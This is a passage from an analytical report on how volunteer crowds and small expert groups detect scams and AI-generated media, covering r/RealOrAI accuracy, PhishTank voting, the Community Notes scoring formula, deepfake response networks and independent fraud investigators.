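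The truth labels rest on the poster's word, and only 37% of posters supplied a label. People also choose items for guess posts because they expect them to be difficult. Someone with a real photograph that looks fake has a good reason to post it, which may account for some of the 55 false alarms. The help posts are closer to what a worried person would bring, but they have no reliable answers to check judgments against.

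Accuracy was similar for photographs (72%) and videos (75%), as calculated from the study's counts, though the sample included only 44 videos. Two of the 898 guess posts were audio, too few to tell whether a forum would recognise a cloned voice.

Elmas compares the community's 72% with the 62% in Roca's game and suggests that discussion gives the community an advantage. Discussion may help, but the two groups saw different images, and members of a forum about AI detection are presumably more interested in the subject than people who try a quiz. A fair test would give both groups the same images.

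A better comparison is between individual comments and majority votes within the forum. Elmas found that 66% of comments giving both a verdict and an explicit reason were right. The result of combining these comments by majority vote depended on how many there were, although voting should help when most comments are right.

| Reasoned comments on the post | Posts | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92 | 65% |
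| Two, in agreement | 26 | 65% |
| Three | 20 | 45% |
| Four or more | 27 | 85% |

If each comment has a 66% chance of being right and the comments are independent, Condorcet's formula predicts that the majority of three will be right 73% of the time. The observed figure was 45%. In nine of the eleven errors in that row, the majority called a real item AI. When commenters share a bias towards answering "AI", two of them can easily outvote a third who is right.

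The samples are small. The 45% figure represents nine of 20 posts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%. With four or more comments, commenters were right on 23 of 27 posts, with an interval of about 67% to 94%. These results don't show that a fourth comment nearly doubles accuracy, because posts that attract four explanations may be easier to judge, or one commenter may have found the original and persuaded the rest. Still, agreement among two or three strangers is weak evidence for someone deciding whether to send money.

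On the 157 posts where Elmas could compare the two, the bot's score was right 72% of the time, against 64% for the majority view among comments that gave reasons. The bot's score draws on the whole thread, including comments without reasons.

#### Growing suspicion

The paper's own test found no significant change in overall accuracy over the year, although Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined. The test gave *p* = 0.22, where *p* now means the chance of a trend at least this strong if accuracy had been constant.

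The odds that members would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month (*p* = 0.007). They also seem to have caught more of the AI items, though that trend narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The two trends roughly cancelled out. Members apparently came to need less evidence before saying "AI", without getting better or worse at telling AI items from real ones.

That would still be a drawback for a volunteer fraud-detection system. Flagging more items catches more fakes at first, but if most items are genuine, the extra false alarms will soon outnumber the extra fakes caught. Elmas does not establish why suspicion grew. Better generators, changing habits on the forum and a different mix of posts could each have contributed.

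#### Looking closely and looking it up

Elmas also used language models to sort 10,745 comments by the kind of reason commenters gave. About 70% of the comments cited something visible or audible, such as strange hands or blurred text. Only 3.9% mentioned checking where the material came from.

Provenance checks appeared far more often in the bot's short summaries of the discussions, at 20.6%. Elmas interprets this as evidence that communities filter out weak arguments and keep strong ones. But some of the increase is expected because each summary covers many comments, which makes any given reason more likely to appear. The summaries also came mostly from help posts. On guess posts, the rules forbid giving away the answer and looking it up would spoil the game, so 3.9% probably understates how often people would check if they suspected fraud.

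The study doesn't measure how often commenters who did a provenance check were right. But finding a copy of the picture from 2015 settles whether AI made it, which an argument about shadows can't do, and one person who finds such a copy can correct a thread full of wrong opinions. Comments that cited a provenance check were also less likely to conclude that AI was responsible (32%, compared with 53% of all comments), which makes these checks a remedy for the community's main fault, too many false alarms. However, a confident commenter with the wrong source could mislead the whole thread.

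Provenance checks can also expose a romance scammer who uses stolen photographs of a real person, since a reverse image search may find the same face under another name. Forum members who instead examine the skin and lighting will correctly answer "real", which may reassure the victim.

### What happens when most items are genuine

About 42% of the posts in Elmas's test were AI-made. This base rate is much lower on most platforms, which reduces precision. The next table applies the earlier precision formula to 1,000 items, using the community's recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 33%.

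| Bad items per 1,000 | Bad items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 (as in the study) | 334 | 193 | 63% |
| 100 | 80 | 297 | 21% |
| 10 | 8 | 327 | 2% |

If one item in a hundred is bad, 327 honest people get a warning for every eight bad items caught. People would stop paying attention to these warnings, and platforms couldn't act on them without a second, much more accurate check.

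Better recall would barely help. Even if the community caught all ten bad items in the last row, only 3% of its flags would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 33% to about 0.8%.

Russell's five readers may be that good, but 300 articles are too few to tell. As a group, they wrongly flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but their true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, if one article in a hundred were AI-generated, only about a third of their flags would be right.

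The last two rows apply to volunteers who judge everything they see, not to forums where people post only what already worries them. Much of a volunteer system's accuracy may therefore come from how people choose what to submit, before anyone votes.

### Judging phishing sites on PhishTank

PhishTank is the best test of how volunteers judge fraud. It is a public list of phishing websites that started well before generative AI. Anyone can submit a suspicious web address, and registered users look at the site and vote on whether it is phishing. They can't see other people's votes until they have voted, which keeps early opinions from influencing later ones. Once enough people have voted, PhishTank publishes the verdict so that security software can use it.

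Moore and Clayton's *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* examined 200,908 submissions to PhishTank from February to September 2007. Users had cast 881,511 votes to reach verdicts on about 176,000 of them. They were unanimous in 97% of cases and rejected 3% of the submissions.

As far as the researchers could tell, the verdicts were mostly right. They found 42 that PhishTank later reversed. In 39 of these, users had wrongly called a site phishing. Thirty of the sites belonged to legitimate banks, and other well-known sites were also misjudged, including eBay's main address. In the other three, users had cleared a phishing site. Twelve of the wrong verdicts had been unanimous.

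The crowd's low error rate, 42 in 176,000 verdicts, overstates its skill, because about 97% of the submissions were phishing and a user who voted "phish" without looking would have been right about 97% of the time. A fairer measure is its error rate on the roughly 5,300 submissions that weren't phishing. The crowd wrongly confirmed at least 39 of these, or 0.7%, which is still far better than the 33% on r/RealOrAI. The 0.7% is a minimum, because Moore and Clayton could count only the mistakes that somebody noticed and disputed.

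Many of the sites were also easy to judge. A single criminal group accounted for 60% of the submissions, and its addresses followed a recognisable pattern, with a bank's name in front of a meaningless domain. Even so, users cleared one address after correctly identifying five others on the same domain.

Phishing may also be easier to judge than other frauds. A page that asks for a bank password on an address that doesn't belong to the bank is almost certainly fraudulent, however convincing generative AI makes it look. Most of the mistakes happened when the address was hard to judge, for instance when a small bank ran its online service from an unfamiliar domain.

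#### Experience and shared mistakes

The 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes, while most of the 3,798 participants submitted or voted only a few times. The result therefore mostly reflects the judgement of a small group rather than a crowd.

Occasional participants made more mistakes. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% from the most active submitters. Some newcomers didn't know what phishing was and sent in ordinary spam or other kinds of scam. People with fewer than 100 submissions supplied less than 7% of the addresses but 60% of the rejected ones.

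The pattern for voting is similar but less certain. PhishTank didn't reveal how individuals voted, so Moore and Clayton used disagreement as a stand-in for error, which means a voter who was right in a dispute counts the same as one who was wrong. People with fewer than 100 votes took part in a disputed verdict 14% of the time, and the most active voters did so 3.7% of the time.

Moore and Clayton also looked for shared errors, the weakness in Condorcet's argument. They identified 161 users who had cast most of their votes in disputed cases, and found that these users voted on the same sites nearly 90 times as often as expected by chance. Some overlap is inevitable because only 3% of sites were disputed, but that could explain a factor of about 33 at most. People who were active in the same week would also have seen the same new sites. The researchers think the most likely explanation for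 the rest is that well-meaning people fell for the same misleading cases.

Even the moderators sometimes disagreed about what counted as phishing. Some included websites that recruit people to launder stolen money, although these don't steal passwords. Such disputes will be more common with AI-enabled fraud in general, where volunteers have to decide whether an exaggerated advertisement or a suspicious job offer is dishonest enough to count as fraud.

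#### How complete the list was

Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a security company's private list over four weeks. Excluding sites run by one large criminal group, PhishTank had 8,296 distinct phishing sites and the company had 8,730. Only 5,711 were on both lists, so each had thousands that the other lacked. The company listed far more of the criminal group's domains, 1,003 to PhishTank's 586.

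Volunteers have sometimes done better than software on this measure. Chia and Knapskog (2012), in *Re-evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Web Security*, found that Web of Trust, a system in which users rated websites, identified more bad domains than three automated services did. A few users made a large share of the contributions there too. Both comparisons are too old to show how volunteers would do against current software.

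#### PhishTank now

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, runs PhishTank, where new entries were still appearing in November 2026. By late 2025, PhishTank had received 8.84 million submissions and 27.4 million votes from 184,664 registered users.

The number of users is misleading because hardly anyone new is joining. An earlier copy of PhishTank's statistics lists 184,651 users. Between that copy and the later one, people submitted about 570,000 more addresses and cast 1.55 million more votes, but only 13 new users appeared. The three most active voters, who have cast 31% of all votes to date, added fewer than 50 votes between them in that period.

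Submissions are just as concentrated. In April 2026, one user had submitted 13 of the latest 15 addresses that the PhishTank home page listed for visitors to help verify. All 13 imitated Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. One energetic person can evidently protect a single brand well, but the list then depends heavily on what that person happens to look for.

Voters now confirm a smaller share of submissions. They confirmed about 85% of those in Moore and Clayton's sample, compared with 47% over PhishTank's whole history. The drop doesn't show that submissions have become less accurate, because the other 53% includes sites that went offline before enough people had voted, as well as addresses that voters rejected.

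The 2007 study seems to have no recent equivalent for PhishTank or any other group that judges scams. The group tests from 2025 and 2026 scored judgments of whether AI made an item, and PhishTank's old verdicts concern fraud that people can often recognize from the web address. Neither shows how often a group of volunteers would be right about a fake investment adviser with a plausible website, a cloned voice and three weeks of friendly messages.

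## How rated notes turn volunteer opinions into public warnings

PhishTank publishes a verdict once it has enough votes, but Community Notes on X also requires agreement between people who usually disagree. X uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that discounts support from people who share an outlook. The rule is meant to produce warnings that both political camps accept, but it also applies to warnings about fake investment schemes.

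### From a draft to a public warning

Suppose a post promises to double any cryptocurrency that readers send to a certain address. A contributor writes a note calling it a scam and links to evidence. Contributors need an X account at least six months old and a verified phone number, and they must rate other people's notes for a while before they can write their own.

A note starts with the status "needs more ratings". Other contributors rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and X won't consider publishing it until it has at least five ratings, as Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*. X's software recalculates the scores every hour and can change the status to "currently rated helpful", which makes the note appear under the post for everyone, or to "currently rated not helpful". The status can keep changing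 until it locks two weeks after the note was created.

Most notes never get a verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since extended to June 2026, covers about 1.87 million notes written from January 2024 onwards. Of these, 9.4% had the status "helpful" and 87.1% still needed more ratings. Contributors had rejected only about 3.5%, so rejection is rarely why a note stays hidden.

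The share of notes that are published has also fallen, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). Indicator, a publication about digital deception, counted about 1,750 notes written and about 130 made public per day in a typical week that May. Those 130 covered all subjects, from wars to celebrity gossip.

### The scoring formula

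X's software counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for the numbers that best predict every rating in the system with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here *u* stands for a rater (a user) and *n* for a note.

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's generosity. People who rate nearly everything helpful have a high i_u.
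- f_u is the rater's position on a scale of outlooks, and f_n is the note's position on the same scale. If both are positive or both are negative, their product is positive, and the rater will probably like the note. If the signs differ, the product is negative.
- i_n is how much better people rate the note than the other terms would predict. X uses it as the measure of helpfulness.

The software estimates contributors' positions from patterns in who agrees with whom, without being given their political views. The resulting scale is largely political because contributors mostly disagree about politics.

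Three people might rate the note on the crypto post as follows. The numbers are invented, with μ = 0.2 and f_n = 0.1. A rating's surplus is the rating minus the sum of μ, the rater's generosity and the outlook term.

| Rater | Rating | Generosity (i_u) | Outlook (f_u × f_n) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |

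B's approval contributes most, because B is a harsh rater from the other side. The average surplus is 0.6.

A partisan note would do much worse. If the note's position were 0.8 and A's were 0.6, outlook would account for 0.48 of A's rating. A's surplus would drop from 0.65 to 0.22, and adding a thousand raters just like A could not get the note published.

To become public, a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5. Its "helpful" ratings must also outnumber its "not helpful" ratings by a large enough margin, and it has to pass several filters, including one for notes that raters mark as incorrect. X then waits roughly another 30 to 60 minutes before showing the note. After that, its i_n can fall to 0.39 and the note will remain public.

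This is X's core model. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues calculate that it and three close variants account for 89.4% of published notes, and other models handle the rest. In Meta's version, contributors can rate notes only as "helpful" or "not helpful", and Meta ignores their ratings until they have submitted ten.

### Why a good note needs so many ratings

The three ratings above average 0.6, well over 0.40, yet the note stays hidden. When X's software fits the formula, it adds a penalty for large values of i_n. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out what this does to a note with *k* ratings and an average surplus of r̄. With the other terms fixed, the best i_n is the one that minimises

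Σ(surplus − i_n)² + 8.97 × i_n²,

and the solution is

i_n = r̄ × *k* / (*k* + 8.97).

This has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with a surplus of zero to every note. With three real ratings, the crypto note scores 0.6 × 3 / 11.97 = 0.15. With the same average, it would score 0.32 after ten ratings and just reach 0.40 after 18. To reach 0.40, a note needs 3.588 / (r̄ − 0.40) ratings, rounded up.

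| Average surplus (r̄) | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | never enough |

The official minimum of five ratings therefore has almost no effect. A note with only five ratings would need an average surplus of 1.12, and a rating's surplus can exceed 1 only if the model predicted a rating below zero.

Without the penalty, a few friends or a lucky start could get a note published. But the penalty also means that any rating with a surplus under 0.40 lowers the score of a note at the threshold, even if the rater meant it as approval. If C's twin became the 19th person to rate the crypto note and chose "somewhat helpful", the score would fall from 0.400 to 0.393. If the note were already public, it would stay public because of the 0.39 allowance. If the 18th and 19th ratings arrived within the same hour, though, the software would process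 them together and the note would stay hidden.

Many notes seem to be stuck only because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found 529,847 waiting notes that met every condition he modelled except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them (178,783) had a high enough average surplus and fell short only on the number of ratings. Most had little prospect of getting more. Among those at least 180 days old, 69% had received no ratings after their third day from contributors who had earned the right to write notes.

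Even with more ratings, some of the 178,783 notes would not have been published. An average of six ratings is unreliable, and some of these notes scored well only because the first few raters happened to like them.

X's public data up to March 2025 contained more than 276 million ratings of 1.76 million notes. That is an average of about 156 per note, nearly nine times what the crypto note needs, but the ratings go mostly to notes on posts that already have a lot of attention. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found published notes on 13.9% of posts where a contributor had objected that no note was needed, against 4.9% of other posts. They had expected the opposite. An objection doesn't make a note more convincing, so the most likely reason is that posts popular enough to attract objections also attract ratings.

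X has tried to reduce the problem. Since late 2025, a second model, the Gaussian scorer, has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them. More drafts alone will not help. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which its chatbot Grok drafts and contributors rate and help revise. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that these notes become public less often than notes by people or by AI alone, and that too little human participation was a major reason. Each version drew about 11 ratings or suggestions on average. Under the core model, a note with 11 ratings would need an average surplus of 0.73.

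### The Web3 Antivirus account

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA), a non-profit that studies online information in Latino communities, counted more than 43,000 notes by the most prolific English-language contributor up to March 2025. This contributor is almost certainly the scam-warning account described earlier. X had published 3.1% of the notes, or about 1,300, compared with about 7% of all English notes. The earlier count of 33,186 notes ended in January 2025, so either the account began writing notes much faster or the two studies counted differently.

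Indicator traced the account to Web3 Antivirus, a cybersecurity startup that uses an automated process to post notes on tweets promoting crypto scams. Its founder, Alex Dulub, said the goal was to help users and to make up for "the limited responsiveness of X's support and technical teams". The notes also link to the company's own website, and Web3 Antivirus' *Protect your crypto with a simple, free browser extension* advertises a product with more than 50,000 installations. X doesn't pay for the notes, but they bring the company visitors, so it is a volunteer only in a loose sense.

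#### Why X published so few of its notes

The simplest explanation is that the notes get too few ratings. Few contributors will see a note on a post from a scammer's new account. X's feed of notes to rate makes this worse, because it favours posts likely to become popular and writers whose earlier notes did well. That makes it hard for an account with a 3.1% success rate to get the ratings that would improve its record.

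DDIA found that 8% of English notes from 2024 had no ratings, compared with 17% of those from early 2025. Some of that rise is an artefact of timing. DDIA downloaded the data two days after the last notes were written, so the newest notes had had little time to collect ratings.

Raters may also have disliked the notes. Thousands of similar warnings linking to one company look like advertising, and contributors who see the same text repeatedly may stop reading it. But automation alone doesn't explain the low rate. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes an AI note writer that had 174 of its 1,143 notes rated helpful, about 15%, though it wrote about a much wider range of subjects.

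Deleted posts are a third possible explanation. The public data omit deleted posts and their notes, so a note whose post was deleted before anyone could rate it should be missing from the 43,000 as well as from the published notes. Deletion could still lower the measured rate if scammers tend to delete a post once a warning appears under it, because the account's published notes would then be the most likely to be missing from the data.

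A researcher could use the public data to distinguish between some of these explanations. The data include every rating and the reasons raters gave, so they could be used to count how many of the 43,000 notes had no ratings, how many had a few good ones, and how many had plenty of bad ones. DDIA didn't publish that breakdown and wrote only that most of the notes probably went unseen or failed to reach consensus.

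Outright rejection probably does not explain why only 3.1% of the account's notes were published, though the evidence is indirect. According to Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, contributors keep the right to write notes only if the community rates most of their notes helpful. The account could not meet that condition if waiting notes counted. If only notes with a verdict count, the account must have had more notes published than rejected, which would leave well over 90% of its notes waiting.

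The data record ratings but not views, so researchers cannot distinguish notes that nobody saw from notes that people saw but did not rate. The data are also of little help in studying deleted posts. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, so researchers without paid access have to look up posts one at a time.

DDIA's founder was uneasy about the account for a different reason. In *DDIA Public Comment to the Meta Oversight Board on Community-Driven Content Moderation*, Braga (2025) warned that a few hyperactive accounts could dominate such a system, and asked for safeguards against "bot-like overparticipation". That worry is reasonable for political notes, but a scam operator can post the same offer hundreds of times, and high-volume accounts may be the only ones willing to write a note on every copy.

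Reusing an approved note, as Meta allows for nearly identical posts, would require fewer ratings. At 18 ratings each, 43,000 separate notes need 774,000 ratings, but a warning that X could copy to matching posts would need only 18. *Community Notes Across Platforms*, a paper from November 2026, tested how well existing notes fit other posts that a matching system had picked out. Human annotators judged the note applicable in 135 of 186 pairs of notes and posts, or 73%. Word-for-word copies of a scam should be easier to match than political claims. But an error rate near 27% would put scam warnings on many honest businesses, so someone would still have to check the matches.

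### Whether a rule for political disputes suits fraud

Conservatives and liberals have little reason to disagree about a post that promises to double people's money. The note's position on the scale will therefore be close to zero and the outlook term will have almost no effect, so the score will be just the average surplus, reduced when there are few ratings. Bridging makes little difference to such a note, but it gives some protection against a fraudster with fake accounts, who has to imitate raters from both sides, although organised groups can do that.

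*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all raters equal influence, regardless of expertise. This is easy to defend when the subject is a president's speech. But when the question is whether a crypto address belongs to a thief, someone who can read the transaction record should count for more than someone who has never owned cryptocurrency. The paper proposes giving each rater a quality score, which should let X reach a verdict with fewer ratings. That would probably help notes about scams more than most, because they are short of ratings.

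Fraud can also divide people in ways the model doesn't capture. Someone who has bought a dubious coin has a financial reason to rate warnings about it unhelpful. A bridging rule could discount these owners' ratings if the model placed them in a distinct group. But X's core model has a single scale, and a coin's owners may be spread along it. Their objections would then look like independent criticism from both sides and lower the note's score. It is unclear how often this happens.

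Raters may also expect more proof than a scam warning can offer. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared the reasons raters gave with how difficult each claim was to check. On harder claims, raters were slightly more likely to complain that a note was missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or biased. Notes about new scams will often have such gaps. A volunteer may know that a website has emptied people's crypto wallets but not who runs it, though the first fact is enough to warn someone about to connect a wallet.

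### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 paper also proposes a way to publish more notes without lowering the 0.40 threshold. X would publish a new note if the ratings behind it were at least as strong as those behind several already published notes.

The comparison uses eight numbers, four for each side of the outlook scale: the weight of supporting ratings, the weight of opposing ratings, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre. A new note beats an old one only if it does at least as well on all eight. X would publish the note if

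- it beats at least five notes that X has published,
- no note that contributors rejected beats it,
- its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings, and
- all of this would still hold if one more person from either side rated it as harshly as possible.

The eight numbers are totals, not averages, so an approving rating can never count against a note as C's did.

Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in the order people had written them. X had published 91,670 of them. The new rule selected 105,019, including 75.4% of those X had published and 35,945 that X had not. If X used the rule alongside its current system, it would publish 39% more notes.

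He judged the quality of the additions using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These contributors hadn't seen the post in their own feeds, so they were less likely to have a stake in the subject.

| Notes published by | Number of notes | Random raters who chose "helpful" over "not helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the new rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
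| The new rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

The additions are about as good as the notes that only X published, but not as good as all of X's published notes taken together, which scored 90.8%. Waiting until the two-week lock before deciding would leave 22,351 additions with a score of 91.0%, but they would appear too late for most readers. The percentages cover only notes that had at least three random ratings, so they are little evidence of the quality of notes that hardly anyone saw. The rule would also make it easier for coordinated accounts to get a bad note published, though harder for them to suppress a good one.

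The paper doesn't report results by subject, so it is unknown how many of the 35,945 additions concerned scams. There may be few. The additions had a median of 50 ratings, almost as many as the 57 for notes X published itself. The rule mainly helps notes that many people have rated and that X came close to publishing, so the crypto note with three ratings would remain unpublished. Laprevotte suggests that a later version could give more weight to precedents on similar subjects. That might get more scam warnings published, if past ones turned out to have needed less support than political notes.

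### How accurate the published notes are

The most favourable evidence comes from a 2024 study, cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports less encouraging results from checking health notes with a system based on language models. Among notes that contributors had rated helpful, 11.7% failed the check for relevance and 14.0% failed for correctness. Two experts reviewed 89 of the failures and concluded that raters often reward good writing over sound evidence.

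The results are not directly comparable, because the second study covered a broader set of health notes and relied on software to find the errors. They still suggest that a "helpful" rating is an imperfect sign that a note is true, even on a subject with plenty of published research to check against.

Neither study concerns scams, and research on note quality sometimes deliberately excludes fraud. To study misinformation, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, removed 44,000 notes containing the words "ad", "spam" or "phishing". Among the remaining English notes, 7% of those rated helpful linked to a professional fact-checker, compared with 1% of those rated not helpful. Notes on certain subjects, including health, science and scams, were more likely to have such links. This is mildly reassuring about the sources scam notes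 cite, but it doesn't show how often the notes were right.

An accuracy rate measured on health notes is unlikely to apply to scam notes. A note about vaccines can cite a study that will still exist in a year, while a note about a new scam often depends on a security company's database or the writer's own reading of a website. A mistake in a scam note also does a different kind of harm, because it labels a particular business as a fraud. The roughly 1,300 published notes from the Web3 Antivirus account are an obvious sample to check, though many of the websites they warned about have probably gone offline.

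## How small groups of experts investigate difficult cases

People who rate a note or vote on a picture usually judge whatever somebody else has posted. Specialists can go and find more evidence. Suppose a retired teacher has sent money to an investment adviser she met online. She still has the chat, some voice messages, the adviser's website address and the cryptocurrency address she paid. A thousand votes on whether the adviser seems genuine would tell her little, but an investigator could:

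- ask for the original voice files, because apps compress recordings and remove traces that detection software needs
- look up when someone registered the website's domain, since a firm with "20 years of experience" shouldn't have a three-week-old address
- follow the payment on the public ledger that most cryptocurrencies keep, which lists every transfer but identifies addresses, not their owners
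- compare the voice with genuine recordings of the person it supposedly belongs to
- apply knowledge of the subject, such as the fact that no honest fund guarantees 3% a day

Other people can check most of this evidence, but collecting it takes time, and few people have the skills.

### Two networks that examine suspected deepfakes

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups send in suspicious files, and media forensics specialists analyse them. About 40 research and commercial experts took part in the pilot, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. They analysed dozens of clips and chose six high-impact cases to investigate in depth.

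Detection software often fails on these files. WITNESS reports that in 36% of the cases analysed, some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result because of heavy compression or unrepresentative training data. Experts can sometimes reach a conclusion when the software can't, so 36% is not the share of cases left unsolved. Other files are too poor in quality for anyone to analyse, and *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), a report on detection tools, reports that some of the Force's experts declined such cases. One unusable video purportedly showed the president of the Philippines taking cocaine.

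The Force's 2025 cases show what people add to the software. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a video presented as evidence in a legal case against protesters in Georgia. Analysis flagged it as AI because of its blurred areas and a red circle, but the experts recognised these as ordinary editing. In another case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of a supposed recording of former Bolivian president Evo Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic.

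Experts can also compare voices. To check a recording of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, one team made an AI version of his voice and compared it with the recording. In a Georgian case, fact-checkers wanted to know whether AI had made the voice on a leaked call and whether the voice belonged to a particular clergyman. They couldn't use an AI detector to confirm the speaker's identity, because a human impersonator would leave no trace of AI.

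This technique could help with fraudulent calls from a "grandchild", since families usually have plenty of genuine recordings for comparison. However, someone would have to record the call, and the Force concentrates instead on material that might cause violence or affect democracy and human rights. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) write that in a third of its 2024 cases, politicians were trying to discredit authentic content by calling it AI-generated. In September 2026, WITNESS announced the first regional version of the Force, to protect Brazil's election (*News and Events*). Ordinary scams are probably a very small part of the Force's work, though WITNESS's descriptions of it give no percentage.

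They don't give a standard turnaround either. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* promises "timely and in-depth analysis", which could mean hours or weeks.

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit is more useful to people who suspect a scam, because anyone can forward audio or video to it on WhatsApp. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian group that works with fact-checkers, set up the tipline with Meta, WhatsApp's owner (Meta, *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline*, 2024). The unit reviewed hundreds of unique files in its first few months, according to its head (Raina, *Year of elections*, 2024).

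The unit's staff first review each file themselves. If they suspect AI, they run several detection tools. If at least three indicate manipulation, they send the file to outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report on its website and sends it to whoever submitted the file.

The three-tool rule saves experts from examining every false alarm. The following example uses invented rates and assumes that staff use five tools that make errors independently.

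| File | Chance that each tool flags it | Chance that at least three of five do |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording | 10% | 0.9% |
| Clear fake | 70% | 84% |
| Noisy fake | 40% | 32% |

When the fake is clear, the rule removes most false alarms and still sends most fakes to the experts. With noisy audio, which Raina says tools have particular trouble identifying, the experts would see only a third of the fakes. Real tools also tend to fail on the same files, so the rule would prevent fewer false alarms than the table shows. Staff can presumably make exceptions when they have another reason to suspect a recording.

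Raina doesn't give the unit's turnaround time, the share of its cases that were inconclusive or the share that were scams, but she mentions financial scam videos featuring well-known business people. In March 2025 the Indian government told the Delhi High Court that AI scam content had increased after the recent elections, according to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025). That observation seems to have come from the unit. Vajiram & Ravi's *Govt Report to Delhi HC Stresses Deepfake Content Disclosure & Labeling*, a summary by an exam-coaching company, attributes it to a "Data Analysis Unit" within the same alliance.

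The unit establishes whether AI made or altered a recording. It leaves fact-checking to its partners, which were 12 media organisations at the time of Raina's article. It sends users the partners' findings along with its own, so someone who forwards a scam video may also learn that the offer is false.

The unit has also helped stop some of the people making fakes. When it reported misuse to ElevenLabs, which sells voice-generation software, the company banned a series of users.

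Neither network depends entirely on volunteers. WITNESS and the Indian unit have staff. Many of the outside experts work for universities or detection companies, so these experts presumably earn a salary even if nobody pays them for a particular case. The people who send in files are the clearest volunteers, especially in India, where they are members of the public.

### Volunteers who trace scammers

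Groups that work on romance scams often begin with photographs. Volunteers at ScamHaters United, for example, publish pictures scammers have stolen, with the false names attached to them. Someone who searches for a new admirer's name may then find a warning. This protects people from a reused identity, but it doesn't identify the scammer.

Marwan Ouarab investigated the case of Anne, a French interior designer who lost about €830,000 to people posing as Brad Pitt. They sent her AI-made and crudely edited pictures, including some of the actor in a hospital bed. Anne had doubts throughout, but the scammers always managed to calm them. *Who Ya Gonna Call?* (Wells, 2026) summarises a magazine story by Mark Seal about the investigation. Ouarab apparently found the scammers within 48 hours, but the authorities had charged nobody and Anne was still trying to recover her money.

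Ouarab runs an investigation service called FindMyScammer, and it is unclear whether he charged Anne. Cryptocurrency investigators are often semi-professional too. The best known uses the pseudonym ZachXBT and lives partly on donations and grants.

An investigation can start from a single clue, as in a ZachXBT case that Mitch Moxley described in The New York Times Magazine in 2025. In August 2024, ZachXBT got an automatic alert about an unusual bitcoin transfer and then saw several larger ones. The sender was using services that charged high fees, which a legitimate owner of that much money would have little reason to do. ZachXBT traced the coins back through the public ledger to one person's holdings, worth about $240 million.

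The thieves had called the owner, pretending to work for Google and then for Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange. They persuaded the owner to share a computer screen, which exposed the keys to the coins. The thieves are not known to have used AI in the deception.

The ledger showed where the coins went, but information about who had taken them came from an anonymous source, who sent ZachXBT screen recordings the thieves had made during the theft. In one recording, somebody used a thief's real name. ZachXBT and other investigators then matched the suspects to social media posts about nightclubs and expensive cars, and passed their findings to the authorities.

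The FBI arrested two men in September 2024, about a month after the theft, and ZachXBT published the findings the next day. By then, investigators had helped freeze about $9 million, less than 4% of what the thieves took. The investigation was unusually successful, in large part because the thieves were careless. Few victims lose enough to attract such effort, and a $500 bank transfer to a scammer doesn't appear on a public ledger that investigators can follow.

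### Researchers who expose fabricated papers

Volunteers who investigate research fraud have an advantage over those who chase scammers, because a suspicious paper stays online with its authors' names on it. Anyone can comment on a paper on PubPeer, anonymously if they wish. Some commenters look for the same image in two supposedly different experiments. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, and two colleagues checked 20,621 biomedical papers for a study published in 2016 and found problematic images in 3.8% of them.

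Other volunteers use software to search for suspicious text. In 2021 the computer scientists Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé, with Alexander Magazinov, described "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". The phrases appeared because cheats had copied text and disguised it with programs that replace words with synonyms. Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches the scientific literature for these phrases, and volunteers then read the papers it finds.

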